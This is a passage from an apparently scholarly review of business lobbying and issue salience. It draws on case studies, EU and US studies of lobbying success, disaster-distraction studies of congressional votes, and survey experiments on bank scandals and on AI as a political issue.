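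Business later suffered an even clearer defeat in Switzerland. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and the public learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006 and collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote. Business opposed the initiative, but Morgan and Ibsen report that 67.9% of voters accepted it in March 2013. The initiative gave shareholders a binding vote on directors' pay and banned severance payments. That November, however, voters rejected by almost two to one a proposal to cap a company's highest salary at twelve times its lowest. Both votes drew wide public attention, and the outcome for business depended on whether most voters agreed with it.

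The contrast between takeovers and pay is an imperfect test of salience because the two issues also differ in other ways. Pay is a simpler subject, so the public needs less help from experts to judge it. Managers also have an obvious personal interest in it, which makes it harder for them to claim to speak for the national economy. Either difference could explain why managers lost on pay. The four takeover cases alone cannot show whether salience explains the outcomes, because takeover rules had low salience in all four countries most of the time.

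A few well-chosen cases can rule out explanations. If a party spends twelve years in government and cannot get the reform it wants, control of government does not explain the result. Cases can also show how influence worked, as the Peters Committee's remit does. But they cannot show how often business wins on quiet issues, especially when the researcher chose the subject because he expected to find quiet politics.

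### Banks and funds after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis came closer to a fair test of the effects of public attention. Rules on banks and investment funds attracted intense attention within months, while the industry and the technical difficulty of the rules stayed much the same.

The political scientist Cornelia Woll studied the EU's rules for hedge funds in *Lobbying under Pressure* (2013). Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds that pool money from wealthy investors and often borrow heavily to increase their bets. Few experts thought they had caused the 2008 financial crisis, but politicians in France and Germany had wanted to regulate them for years. The European Commission proposed a directive in April 2009. Britain, home to most of Europe's hedge fund managers, pressed for a lighter version.

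The final law, passed in 2011, required fund managers to obtain a licence and report to supervisors, which much of the industry had hoped to avoid. The Commission had also wanted the power to limit borrowing, but under the final text managers set their own limits, and national supervisors may impose stricter ones. Because of public attention, the funds lost the argument over whether they should be regulated at all, but they still did well on the details. The British government's support may explain that success just as well as the funds' own lobbying does.

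One of the two reforms Lisa Kastner compares in *Civil Society and Financial Regulation* (2018) is the creation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Consumer groups and unions campaigned for an agency to protect people who borrow or hold bank accounts, and Congress created it in 2010 despite opposition from banks and the Chamber of Commerce. Kastner attributes much of the campaigners' success to their allies inside government, at a time when voters were angry with banks. Car dealers, who arrange loans for many Americans, won an exemption from the bureau's authority. Big banks had lost the public's sympathy, but local car dealers still had supporters in every congressional district. Public attention kept the banks from blocking the agency, but it did not hurt all businesses equally.

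Kastner's other case is the European tax on financial transactions. The Commission proposed in 2011 to charge 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives. Taxing the banks was popular, and the industry could not keep the idea off the agenda. It warned instead that pension savers and ordinary companies would bear the cost, and other businesses joined in. EU tax laws need the support of every member state, and this proposal never had it. Eleven countries agreed in 2013 to go ahead without the rest, but never adopted the joint tax. In this case salience changed the industry's methods and delayed its victory. The unanimity rule also helped the industry, which needed only a few governments to resist and could wait for public anger to fade.

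Eileen Keller's *Noisy Business Politics* (2018) is the strongest evidence against the idea that attention always weakens business. German banks warned that the EU's capital requirements would reduce credit for small firms, but they first had to persuade other companies and trade unions that the requirements would affect them. Morgan and Ibsen describe how this raised the salience of a technical subject and made looser rules attractive to politicians looking for votes. The EU law of 2013 cut the capital that banks must hold against loans to small firms by almost a quarter. The banks used salience to win by drawing attention away from their own profits, an issue on which voters had little sympathy for them.

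In Britain, public attention defeated the banks' joint opposition to a strict reform and left them lobbying separately over its details. A commission under the economist John Vickers recommended in 2011 that large banks separate their high-street business from their investment banking, and Parliament put this into law in 2013. Culpepper summarises a study by Scott James, which found that once the government had clearly decided on a strict reform, each bank concentrated on its own problems. A bank with a large investment arm had far more to lose from the separation than one that mostly took deposits and lent to households, so the government could play the banks off against each other.

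Together, these cases support a weaker claim than Culpepper's sentence about business power and salience. Public attention often decided whether a reform happened, but it had less effect on the details, which usually came later, when fewer people were watching. Businesses could sometimes turn public attention to their advantage.

### Who makes an issue salient, and who benefits when it is not

Morgan and Ibsen edited a 2021 special issue of *Politics & Society* on quiet politics. In his reply, Culpepper agrees only in part with their view that no policy area is quiet or noisy by nature. He writes in a footnote that income tax, immigration, trade and executive pay are typically salient because voters in most places care about them, even if their importance rises and falls with events.

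The disagreement affects how to read the case studies. If groups choose which issues to publicise, they will tend to pick those on which they expect public support. Business would then lose more often on publicised issues partly because its opponents chose issues they expected to win. Culpepper's point about characteristic salience reduces this problem for subjects like income tax, but not for obscure clauses in a technical law, because someone has to decide that such a clause is worth a campaign.

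In the same special issue, Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Larsen mapped who sat together on the boards of important Danish institutions. They found employers and unions from the exporting industries at the centre of the network. These groups negotiated pay and labour reforms together and kept wages competitive, while unions in construction and the public sector mostly had to follow deals they had not made. Sometimes the excluded unions or the press publicised how a deal would hurt particular workers, and union members rejected it. Dansk Metal, the powerful metalworkers' union, could then find it safer to side with other unions than with employers. Quiet politics therefore favours organised insiders, who are usually companies but can include some workers at the expense of others.

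Besides discrediting experts, populism threatens business insiders by dividing them. Populist parties campaign on issues such as trade and immigration, which set exporters against domestic firms. Before the Brexit referendum, most large companies warned of economic losses, but the manufacturers JCB and Dyson supported leaving. Other firms kept silent for fear of offending customers. Leave campaigners dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear".

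Swiss companies used similar warnings successfully against the inheritance tax. Morgan and Ibsen attribute the different results largely to unity among businesses. A threat to leave is more convincing when other companies do not contradict it. Swiss business leaders had become less involved in national politics, but they agreed on the need for international expansion, and their companies could credibly invest elsewhere.

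### Ireland and Hungary: bargains that outlasted a crisis

In the same special issue, Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan examine structural power in two countries that depend on foreign investment. Ireland attracted American technology companies with low corporate taxes and trained workers, while Hungary attracted German carmakers. The financial crisis hit both countries hard and made their politics very noisy, but neither government abandoned its bargain with these companies.

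In Ireland, the state took over the debts of failed banks and then cut public spending and the pay of state employees. Voters were furious about austerity, but the arrangements with foreign companies were not part of the debate. This was partly because Irish-owned firms in banking, retail and utilities had also profited from the growth model, so there was little nationalist resentment of foreign capital. Ireland's two main parties were also both moderately right-wing, so voters had no large party that opposed the model. Technology companies became more influential during these years, as Google, Amazon and others expanded.

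The dependence was mutual, since the companies relied on Ireland's tax rules and on its government to defend them in Brussels. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Although the case was among the most publicised in corporate tax, the Irish government challenged the order in court, and lost in 2024. Ministers may have had many reasons for the challenge, but Apple did not need to persuade them that Ireland's reputation among foreign investors was at stake.

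Hungary shows that this protection is selective. Viktor Orbán's government, in power from 2010, attacked foreign influence in public while still working quietly with carmakers to train workers and attract more investment. But it taxed foreign banks heavily and tried to return the sector to Hungarian ownership. Attacking the banks was popular because many Hungarians had borrowed in foreign currencies, and their debts soared when Hungary's currency fell. Culpepper points out that BMW and the bank Bayerische Landesbank, both large German companies, were in very different positions in Hungary. Orbán needed carmakers for growth and exports but thought he could replace foreign banks with Hungarian ones.

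## Statistical studies of who gets what they lobby for

Case studies cannot show how often business wins, so other researchers have taken large samples of political issues, recorded what each lobby wanted, and checked what the government did. If Culpepper is right, business should win more often on the issues that fewer people followed. Most of these studies measure preference attainment, meaning whether a group got what it wanted, so they do not show whether its lobbying caused the outcome. Because nobody polls voters about hundreds of obscure clauses, researchers often estimate salience by counting newspaper articles or measuring how far the groups involved disagree.

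Business does worse in these data than most people would expect.

### Business in Washington

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) compares 2,364 positions that the US Chamber of Commerce took over about forty years with what Congress did, and finds that the Chamber tended to lose without public support. But the Chamber represents business as a whole, so it has little reason to take a position on a technical rule that matters to one industry. Smith's sample is therefore poor evidence about quiet politics, though it is good evidence about the noisy kind.

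In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) used a sample that could include obscure issues. They picked organisations at random from the 1996 register of lobbyists and asked each one about the issue it had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. According to *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2010), a later paper from the same project, the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and grouped the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of those who wanted the same outcome. The team then followed every issue for four years to see which sides got what they wanted.

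The relationship between a side's money and policy change was close to zero, according to American Affairs. One reason is that rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Another is that existing policy is hard to change, whoever wants to change it. American telecommunications companies wanted to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone services, and they found a member of Congress who could take credit for saving consumers millions. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) says the proposal seemed to have everything in its favour but still failed.

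Money can matter even when its correlation with lobbying success is near zero. PPI, a Washington think tank, points out that both sides often had large resources, which suggests that it costs a lot to lobby at all. The sample began with registered lobbyists, so people who could not afford one had no chance of getting their issue into it.

On the same 98 issues, business's success rate varied with whether it had an opponent. Penn State's *Businesses don't always get what they want*, a university press release about a later article by the team, says that business and citizen groups had roughly equal chances when they opposed each other. When business had no opposition, it got what it wanted within four years 89% of the time. Unopposed citizen groups succeeded 33% of the time.

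The 89% figure fits Culpepper's theory better than any other American figure, but it concerns opposition rather than public attention. Business may also go unopposed because it is asking for little. Hojnacki's example is funding for an army helicopter, which few people had reason to oppose. The political setting may have helped too, since business did better in the last two years of the study, under George W. Bush's business-friendly administration.

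Martin Gilens used a much larger sample of 1,779 survey questions about policy and checked whether each policy had changed four years later. American Affairs reports that the views of average citizens had little or no effect, and that the views of affluent citizens had almost twice the effect of business groups. An individual business group was about as successful as an individual mass-membership group, but there were many more business groups. Gilens could include only policies that pollsters had asked about. Few pollsters ask about details such as the wording of a reporting duty, so his data barely cover the quietest issues.

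### Comments on agency rules

Federal agencies write much of American regulation. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Most of these rules get little public attention, so they are a natural place to study quiet politics.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes that agencies then made. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what business commenters had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Culpepper would expect this of obscure rules. However, the study has no famous rules for comparison, so it cannot show that business would have done worse with the public watching.

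*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that organisations cite when lobbying on AI, not whether they get what they lobby for. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical sources, a tactic known as information capture. They found the reverse, estimating that a company's comment of typical length contains about four citations, while one from a university or civil society organisation contains more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited laws and government documents much more often than their members did.

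Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. But a citation count misses what a company knows about its own products. An AI developer can describe how it tests a model without citing anyone, and an official may find that more useful than a long list of citations. The study also cannot show who won, because many of the 40 files have not led to a rule. It cannot test the effect of public attention either, because the researchers removed mass campaigns and more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals, which were the clearest signs of public interest in the files.

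Even an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

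### Business in Brussels

Christine Mahoney compared Washington and Brussels in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007), using interviews with 149 lobbyists on 47 issues. American disputes tended to end with one side, often business, getting everything it wanted. In Brussels, more participants got part of what they wanted. Mahoney attributes much of the difference to the fact that American politicians need to raise money for elections and European Commission officials do not.

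*The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver 2011) measured the success of 2,696 groups on 56 issues, using computer analysis of texts submitted to Commission consultations. A group's success varied with the salience of the issue and the relative size of the coalition that wanted the same outcome. The characteristics of individual groups had no systematic effect, so on this evidence a company's success depends more on its allies than on its being a company.

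The most detailed European study finds that business does clearly worse than its opponents. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, examined 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They asked Commission officials to identify the disputed issues in each proposal and to place everyone involved on a scale from 0 to 100. This gave them 112 issues and 1,043 positions, of which 651 belonged to business. They then scored each group's success as

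s = |x − RP| − |x − O|

where x is what the group wanted, O is the outcome, and RP is the "reversion point", the policy that would apply if the law failed. A positive score means that the group was better off with the law than without it.

One of their examples is a limit on tyre noise. Without a law there would be no new limit, so RP is 0. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no new limit, and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The final law was at 75. The manufacturers' score is therefore |0 − 0| − |0 − 75| = −75, and the environmental groups' score is |100 − 0| − |100 − 75| = 75.

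By this measure, 39% of business groups gained more than five points from the law and 44% lost more than five. Among citizen groups, 65% gained and 12% lost. The average scores vary with the amount of disagreement and with the European Parliament's role:

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| **All issues** | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| **Low conflict between groups** | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| **High conflict between groups** | −8.7 | 28.1 |
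| **Parliament only consulted** | 23.6 | 14.1 |
| **Parliament decides jointly with the Council** | −2.6 | 30.8 |

Business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups after Dür and colleagues controlled for conflict, technical knowledge, media attention and other differences. They found no clear difference between business and citizen groups where groups largely agreed, but the gap grew as the groups' positions moved apart.

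Dür and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the Commission gains responsibility and standing by producing laws, so it looks for proposals likely to pass. Most of these regulate business, and citizen groups, which often want such laws, become the Commission's allies. Of the 125 proposals the Commission introduced in 2008 under the procedure that gives Parliament an equal say, only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn when the study was written. A company that wants no new rules therefore starts at a disadvantage in Brussels, whereas it has an advantage in Washington because most proposals there fail.

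The score also depends on what the outcome is compared with. In the study, the median business group's position was 27, the median citizen group's was 100, and the median outcome was 50. Business was closer to the final law, but citizen groups had gained far more compared with having no law.

Whether a company won or lost on the AI Act can depend on what the final law is compared with. Suppose a company wants no duties on its models, scored as 0, while the Parliament's text scores 80 and the final law 30. Dür and colleagues' formula gives the company −30, a clear defeat, because it would have preferred no law. Only a comparison with the Parliament's text captures the negotiations in which the duties shrank, and by that measure the company gained 50 points. A study can therefore find that business usually loses in EU law-making even if business does very well in the last months before a law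 is agreed.

A later book by Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, states the conclusion more mildly, finding business no more influential than other interests.

### Media coverage and public support

Dür and colleagues also counted articles about each proposal in five newspapers and found no relation between media attention and success. This does not necessarily contradict Culpepper, because their model estimates the average effect of coverage across all groups, which would be zero if coverage helped citizen groups and hurt business by the same amount. Testing his claim would require estimating the effect on business separately, as they did for conflict.

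Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, came closer to such a test. They surveyed 183 lobbyists about 41 EU issues and counted a group as influential if it said so itself and at least one other group agreed. They then estimated how a group's chance of being influential changed with the size of its staff:

| | 1 member of staff | 50 members of staff |
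|---|---|---|
| **Little media attention** | 3% | 70% |
| **High media attention** | 25% | 7% |

The study compares rich groups with poor ones. A large environmental organisation counts as rich and a small trade association as poor, so the table does not show how businesses as a group did. A lobbying office of fifty people is also very large, and estimates for extreme cases are less reliable.

Lobbyists may see a group as influential even when it doesn't get the outcome it wants. Stevens and De Bruycker illustrate their result with the financial transaction tax, on which a campaign group with five staff was seen as influential, while a savings banks' association with more than thirty was not. Yet the joint European tax never came into force, so the banks got the outcome they preferred.

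A follow-up, *The people versus the money* (2024), adds public opinion and measures influence by the share of surveyed lobbyists who named a group as influential. Groups with more staff had more influence, but only if at least half of the European public agreed with them. Public support did not help groups with few staff. Business groups were no more influential than civil society groups. The follow-up uses the same 41 issues and 183 survey responses as the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (2023) covers six climate issues and also finds that both money and public support are associated with lobbying success.

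*With a Little Help from the People* (Rasmussen, Mäder and Reher, 2018) studied national public opinion on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Advocates were more likely to get what they wanted when the public agreed with them. But public support made no difference for some of the lobbies that people fear most, which *The people versus the money* identifies as business. If business does as well without public support as with it, that fits quiet politics, but it does not show that attention would change the result, because the study measures opinion and not salience.

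### Issues that never enter the sample

Dür and colleagues included a proposal only if at least two of five leading newspapers had mentioned it, apart from six proposals added as a check. The filter removed purely procedural measures, but probably also some of the quietest issues. Rasmussen and colleagues took their issues from opinion surveys and found the advocates in news reports, which has a similar effect.

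An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that officials consider 100 possible rules that business opposes.

| | Possible rules | Business wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dropped or settled before a proposal** | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| **Proposed, but not in the newspapers** | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| **Proposed and in the newspapers** | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| **All** | 100 | 74 | 74% |

A researcher who samples from newspapers sees only the 20 rules in the third row and concludes that business loses most of the time. Sampling from all published proposals gives 29 business wins out of 50, or 58%. The true figure is 74%, and measuring the 20 famous cases more carefully would not reveal it. The newspaper sample also has no quiet issues to compare with the noisy ones, so the researcher cannot tell how much difference public attention makes.

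The table illustrates only what selection could do. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that if business has great influence before a proposal appears, their study captures only a struggle over "the last chips on the table". But they add that business often strongly opposed the Commission's proposals. If companies had already controlled the agenda, they would have had less to oppose.

According to an article by ACES (2021), a European studies centre at the University of Amsterdam, the political scientist Marcel Hanegraaff noticed that studies finding business not especially influential had left out the choice of which issues to take up. When he examined that choice, he found that multinational companies were particularly influential.

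Frederik Stevens reached nearly the opposite result in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* (2025). The study used interviews with 37 Commission officials and 148 lobbyists about 56 issues, including some that groups wanted to keep off the agenda. Citizen groups were more influential than business because they could tell the Commission what the public wanted, but only when they attracted media attention. Otherwise, the two kinds of group were closer to equal. The first row of the invented table may therefore overstate business influence. The result supports Culpepper's view that attention weakens business's relative influence, but it does not show that business dominates whenever attention is absent.

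Samples of lobbyists also miss companies that do not need to lobby. *Structural lobbying power* draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Business groups and groups from economically important sectors reported the same on Covid-19 policy. These results are consistent with structural power, but respondents were judging their own success, and governments may have had their own good reasons to keep large employers open.

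### Attention as a result of conflict

Public attention can correlate with business defeats even if it has no effect on them. Schattschneider argued that the losing side in a conflict tries to draw in the public. For example, a consumer group that has failed to persuade officials may go to the newspapers, and reporters cover the issue because it is now contested. The data then show heavy coverage of an issue that is difficult for business, but the difficulty may come from the consumer group, which existed before the coverage and would have opposed the companies without it.

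The bias can also run the other way. If citizen groups go to the press mainly when they are about to lose, business will win many of the issues that get the most coverage. Attention may have reduced the number of those wins, but the correlation will make attention look harmless to business, or even helpful.

Statistical controls solve only part of the problem. A researcher can compare issues with the same amount of conflict but different amounts of coverage. However, coverage may hurt business by bringing new opponents into the dispute, in which case holding conflict constant removes some of the effect the researcher is trying to find. Dür and colleagues avoid the question by treating conflict as given. They argue that interest groups, especially citizen groups, have too few resources to expand most disputes at will. This is plausible for a small consumer group but less so for a large campaign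 with allies in Parliament.

### How far the correlations support the theory

The best-supported finding is that business does better when organised opponents are absent. It appears in both the American and the European data, with different measures of success. It fits the condition that business faces no expert opponent, but it differs from Culpepper's claim about voters, because an industry can face determined opponents, or none, whether or not the public is paying attention.

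There is less evidence that media attention itself has an effect. Most of it comes from Stevens's work with De Bruycker and his later study of the agenda, which both cover the EU and rely partly on lobbyists' judgements of their own influence. Research from 2023 to 2026 mostly extends this work to public opinion or earlier stages of policymaking. An independent replication of the 2020 study that used new issues and separated business from other wealthy groups would be more useful.

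The near-even record of business against organised opponents is a problem for Hacker and Pierson, who expect its greater resources to prevail even when the public is watching. They could reply that business has the resources to try again after losing. Hojnacki says that well-funded companies can "lose battles, but still win the war", and in her team's data business did much better after four years than over a shorter period. A study that stops when a law passes would also miss any gains companies make afterwards in guidelines and enforcement.

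## Experiments on public attention: distracted news and survey tests

Correlations cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of whatever attracted it, so a test requires a change in attention that has nothing to do with the law in question. Disasters provide natural experiments of this kind because they take airtime away from politics. On 17 June 2015, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The next day, the US House of Representatives voted on a bill to repeal a tax on medical devices, and viewers were less likely to hear about the vote than they would have been on a normal evening.

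### House votes when disasters fill the news

In *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024) used this vote and 665 others from 2005 to 2018 to examine whether representatives side with donors against their own voters when the news is focused on other events. They quote a former congressman, Vin Weber, as saying that if nobody else cares much about an issue, "the special interest will get its way."

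Balles and colleagues inferred what voters in each district wanted from local political donors, because no survey asks voters in every district about hundreds of bills. For example, if a donor worked for a renewable energy company and that industry supported a bill, they counted the donor as a supporter. They treated a district as having a clear preference when more than 62.5% of the donors with a known position were on the same side. Donors are richer than most voters and care more about politics, but the measure correlated strongly with results of Californian ballot votes and with answers to national election surveys.

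The researchers then added up the campaign money each representative had received in the previous election cycle from groups on the opposite side to the district and, separately, from groups on the same side. Finally, they identified the days when a deadly disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting had crowded out other news. They set aside bills possibly linked to the event, such as an immigration bill after a terrorist attack. In all, 63 votes fell on days of peak distraction.

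In simplified form, their model is

A = β₁C + β₂P + β₃(C × D) + β₄(P × D) + controls

A is 100 if the representative votes as the district prefers and 0 if not. C is money, in units of $10,000, from groups that oppose the district's preference, and P is money from groups that share it. D is 1 on a day of peak distraction and 0 on an ordinary day. The controls account for anything about a representative in a given year, or about a particular vote, that would affect the result regardless of donations.

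The estimates for β₁ and β₃ are −7.4 and −11.2. On an ordinary day, an extra $10,000 from opposing groups is therefore associated with a 7.4-percentage-point lower chance that a representative votes as the district prefers. On a day of peak distraction, the same amount is associated with an 18.7-point lower chance. Distraction did not clearly change the association for money from groups that agreed with the district, which makes sense because representatives who voted with those groups had nothing to hide from their voters.

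β₁ does not show that money buys votes, since groups tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. β₃ is better evidence of an effect of attention, because a hurricane cannot change who donated the year before. The effect was also larger where a district was more united, and it disappeared where opinion was evenly split. A representative who votes against half the district whatever they do gains little from being unobserved.

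Balles and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of distraction between competitive and safe districts. The effect should be larger in competitive districts if representatives behave better because they fear losing their seats, but with only 63 votes on distracted days, the study could easily have missed a difference. The conflict they studied is also fairly rare, since in 81% of cases the representative had received no money from groups opposed to the district's preference.

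In *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) ran a similar test using only natural disasters. They left out shootings and terrorist attacks because an interest group may change its position after one, as the gun lobby might after a shooting. They matched 200 American disasters with votes on 1,525 bills and checked whether each representative voted with the groups that had given the most to their campaign. For example, Patrick McHenry of North Carolina voted for a bill to weaken consumer protection in car lending after receiving $254,050 from its supporters and $1,000 from its opponents.

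The American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025) gives the main result of the published version, *Pandering in the Shadows*. Representatives voted with their donors about 80% of the time in the three days before a disaster. In the three days beginning with the disaster, the figure rose to about 86%, then returned to normal. Television news cut its political coverage in those same three days, and local newspapers mentioned individual representatives less often. The 2018 version found the effect even among representatives whose own districts escaped the disaster, so local emergencies do not explain it.

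Kaplan and colleagues did not measure what voters wanted, so some of the extra votes for donors may have suited voters too. They also point out that a representative whom nobody is watching may follow their conscience and happen to agree with their donors. Balles and colleagues deal with the first problem but not the second. Both studies take interest groups' positions from the same organisation, MapLight, and cover the same chamber in nearly the same years, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would give.

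Researchers disagree about whether party leaders schedule votes to take advantage of disasters. Balles and colleagues found signs that they do, but only when control of the government was split between the parties. The majority party's donors and voters more often disagreed about bills that reached a vote while the public was distracted. Kaplan and colleagues found that bills voted on after a disaster attracted no more interest-group money, and no more groups taking a public position, than bills voted on before it. Both findings can be true, since donors and voters can disagree about a bill without it attracting more money.

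James Snyder and David Strömberg studied lasting differences in coverage in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010). A local newspaper has more reason to cover a member of Congress if most of its readers live in that member's district, but newspaper markets and district boundaries often do not match. According to Kaplan and colleagues, members in districts with a better match voted less along party lines and appeared more often as witnesses at congressional hearings. Evidence from redrawn districts suggested that members voted less along party lines because better-informed voters chose more moderate members, and that they appeared at more hearings because coverage gave sitting members a reason to do so. Coverage did not seem to change sitting members' ideological positions, whereas the disaster studies find that sitting members change some votes within days.

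### How far the House results apply to quiet politics

The disaster studies are good evidence that attention can change votes at the margin. But a disaster reduces attention to all politics for a few days, which in the voter-attention models raises the share of uninformed voters without changing any issue's salience. A disaster also cannot do much to reduce coverage of a bill that would have received none anyway. The effect therefore probably comes from bills that would otherwise have made the news, and the studies may be least informative about the most obscure rules.

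They also concern final votes on finished bills. A company that has already persuaded a committee to remove a duty from the draft can accept a public vote for the rest. Balles and colleagues note that earlier research found that amendments are important to interest groups. If donors have most of their influence over amendments, the effect on final votes understates their total influence.

Agency officials do not run for election or collect campaign money, so the results may not carry over to the rules they write. Elected executives do seem to time some decisions around the news. Balles and colleagues cite work by Milena Djourelova and Ruben Durante, who found that American presidents tend to sign unpopular executive orders just before predictable big news events. As in the study of House scheduling, the pattern appears only under divided government, when opponents in Congress are ready to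 criticise.

Evidence from the House is even harder to apply to Brussels, because a trilogue leaves no record of individual votes that a researcher could match with the evening news. A similar study of the European Parliament's votes might be possible, but those votes take place before or after the closed negotiation, so they wouldn't show what happened during it.

### Whether news about a scandal changes what voters want

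The disaster studies cover districts where people already have a preference. On many technical rules, most people have no settled view, so public attention would hurt business only if news coverage led them to form one. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news about bank scandals makes people want stricter financial regulation. They surveyed people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2020.

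Each participant read one randomly chosen news article. Five versions described a real scandal at a large bank in the reader's country, such as Wells Fargo in the United States. One kept to the facts, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one focused on a victim, and one blamed close ties between banks and politicians. The control group read ordinary business news about a non-bank company, such as Office Depot. Everyone then gave their views on six statements, including one that executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5.

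With all six countries combined, each version of the scandal raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, a small change equal to 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. A favourable article about the bank and its chief executive had no significant effect. The researchers repeated the test later that year with different banks and scandals, using only the version about ties to politicians, and found an effect of 0.06 points.

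Results for individual countries were less consistent. The effect was statistically significant both times only in Australia and France, and neither time in Switzerland. Culpepper and colleagues suggest that the Swiss react less because banks are so important to their economy and because they trust banks more. The first reason is doubtful, since finance makes up 10% of the Swiss economy but nearly as much of Australia's (8.9%), where the articles had an effect. Trust is more plausible, since the most common Swiss answer about trust in big banks was the middle of the scale, while in the other five countries it was the lowest possible score.

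A scandal may therefore work best when people already dislike the industry. Liam Kneafsey and Aidan Regan have used experiments to study media coverage of corporate tax avoidance in Ireland, where loyalties are more mixed. Apple's tax bill can look like an injustice to one reader, while another sees it as a reason the company employs people in Cork.

Like an ordinary poll, the *Banklash* scale measures what people want, not how much it affects their vote. For Culpepper's argument to work, coverage must also make the issue affect their vote more, or at least make politicians believe that it does.

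Coverage can also make people angry without changing what they want. In 2018 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, kept misconduct by Australian banks on the front pages. That December, Culpepper and Lee gave Australians one of three articles for their study *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*. The first described the victims and ended with a call to break up the big banks, which suited the Labor Party. The second blamed a weak regulator and called for tougher punishment, which was closer to the governing Liberals' position. The third combined both stories and concluded that the banks had captured the whole system and that both parties were at fault.

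The researchers expected the combined article to have the least effect because its two explanations would compete. All three articles made readers angry and disgusted, but only the combined article changed their policy preferences, and its effect was significant only among people who did not identify with a party. The timing may explain part of this. After a year of headlines, the participants had probably already formed a view of the banks, so one more article about victims could add little.

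Anger played a larger role in the later six-country survey. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, anger accounted for some of the effect of scandal coverage on support for regulation. Anger may be necessary but not enough, if readers also need to connect the misconduct with a rule that could have prevented it.

According to Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, the 2010 hearings on the American bank Goldman Sachs gave reporters a clear story about how the bank had made money during the financial crisis, and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, became the face of finance. Culpepper, Jung and Lee write that Republicans then dropped their attempt to block the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American bank reform after the crisis. No experiment can test what would have happened without the hearings, but the episode shows that coverage can matter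 in a way a survey of individual readers would miss, because senators had to judge how their resistance would look while Goldman Sachs was in the news.

### Whether political messages can make AI an issue

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on AI, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The public seemed ready for a political campaign. Among people who had not read any message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Yet the main parties' leaders and programmes hardly mentioned it.

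The researchers randomly assigned people to read a short statement by an invented politician or nothing. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. People had to answer questions about their statement correctly to continue.

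They then said whether politicians should intervene and why. Next they could choose one of three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the three statements, or decline them all. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

| | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants politicians to intervene** | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
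| **Mentions job losses as a reason** | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| **Willing to sign a petition** | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The statements changed opinions in the expected direction, but none made people significantly more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic one. Support fell mostly among people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs at the start. In Schattschneider's account of political conflict, these are the onlookers whom the losing side would want to draw into the conflict.

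Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, and that politicians therefore have good reason to avoid it, but their results support a narrower conclusion. A campaigner for stricter rules would use something like the pessimistic statement, which increased demand for intervention. The statement did not turn that extra demand into action, but it did not put people off signing either.

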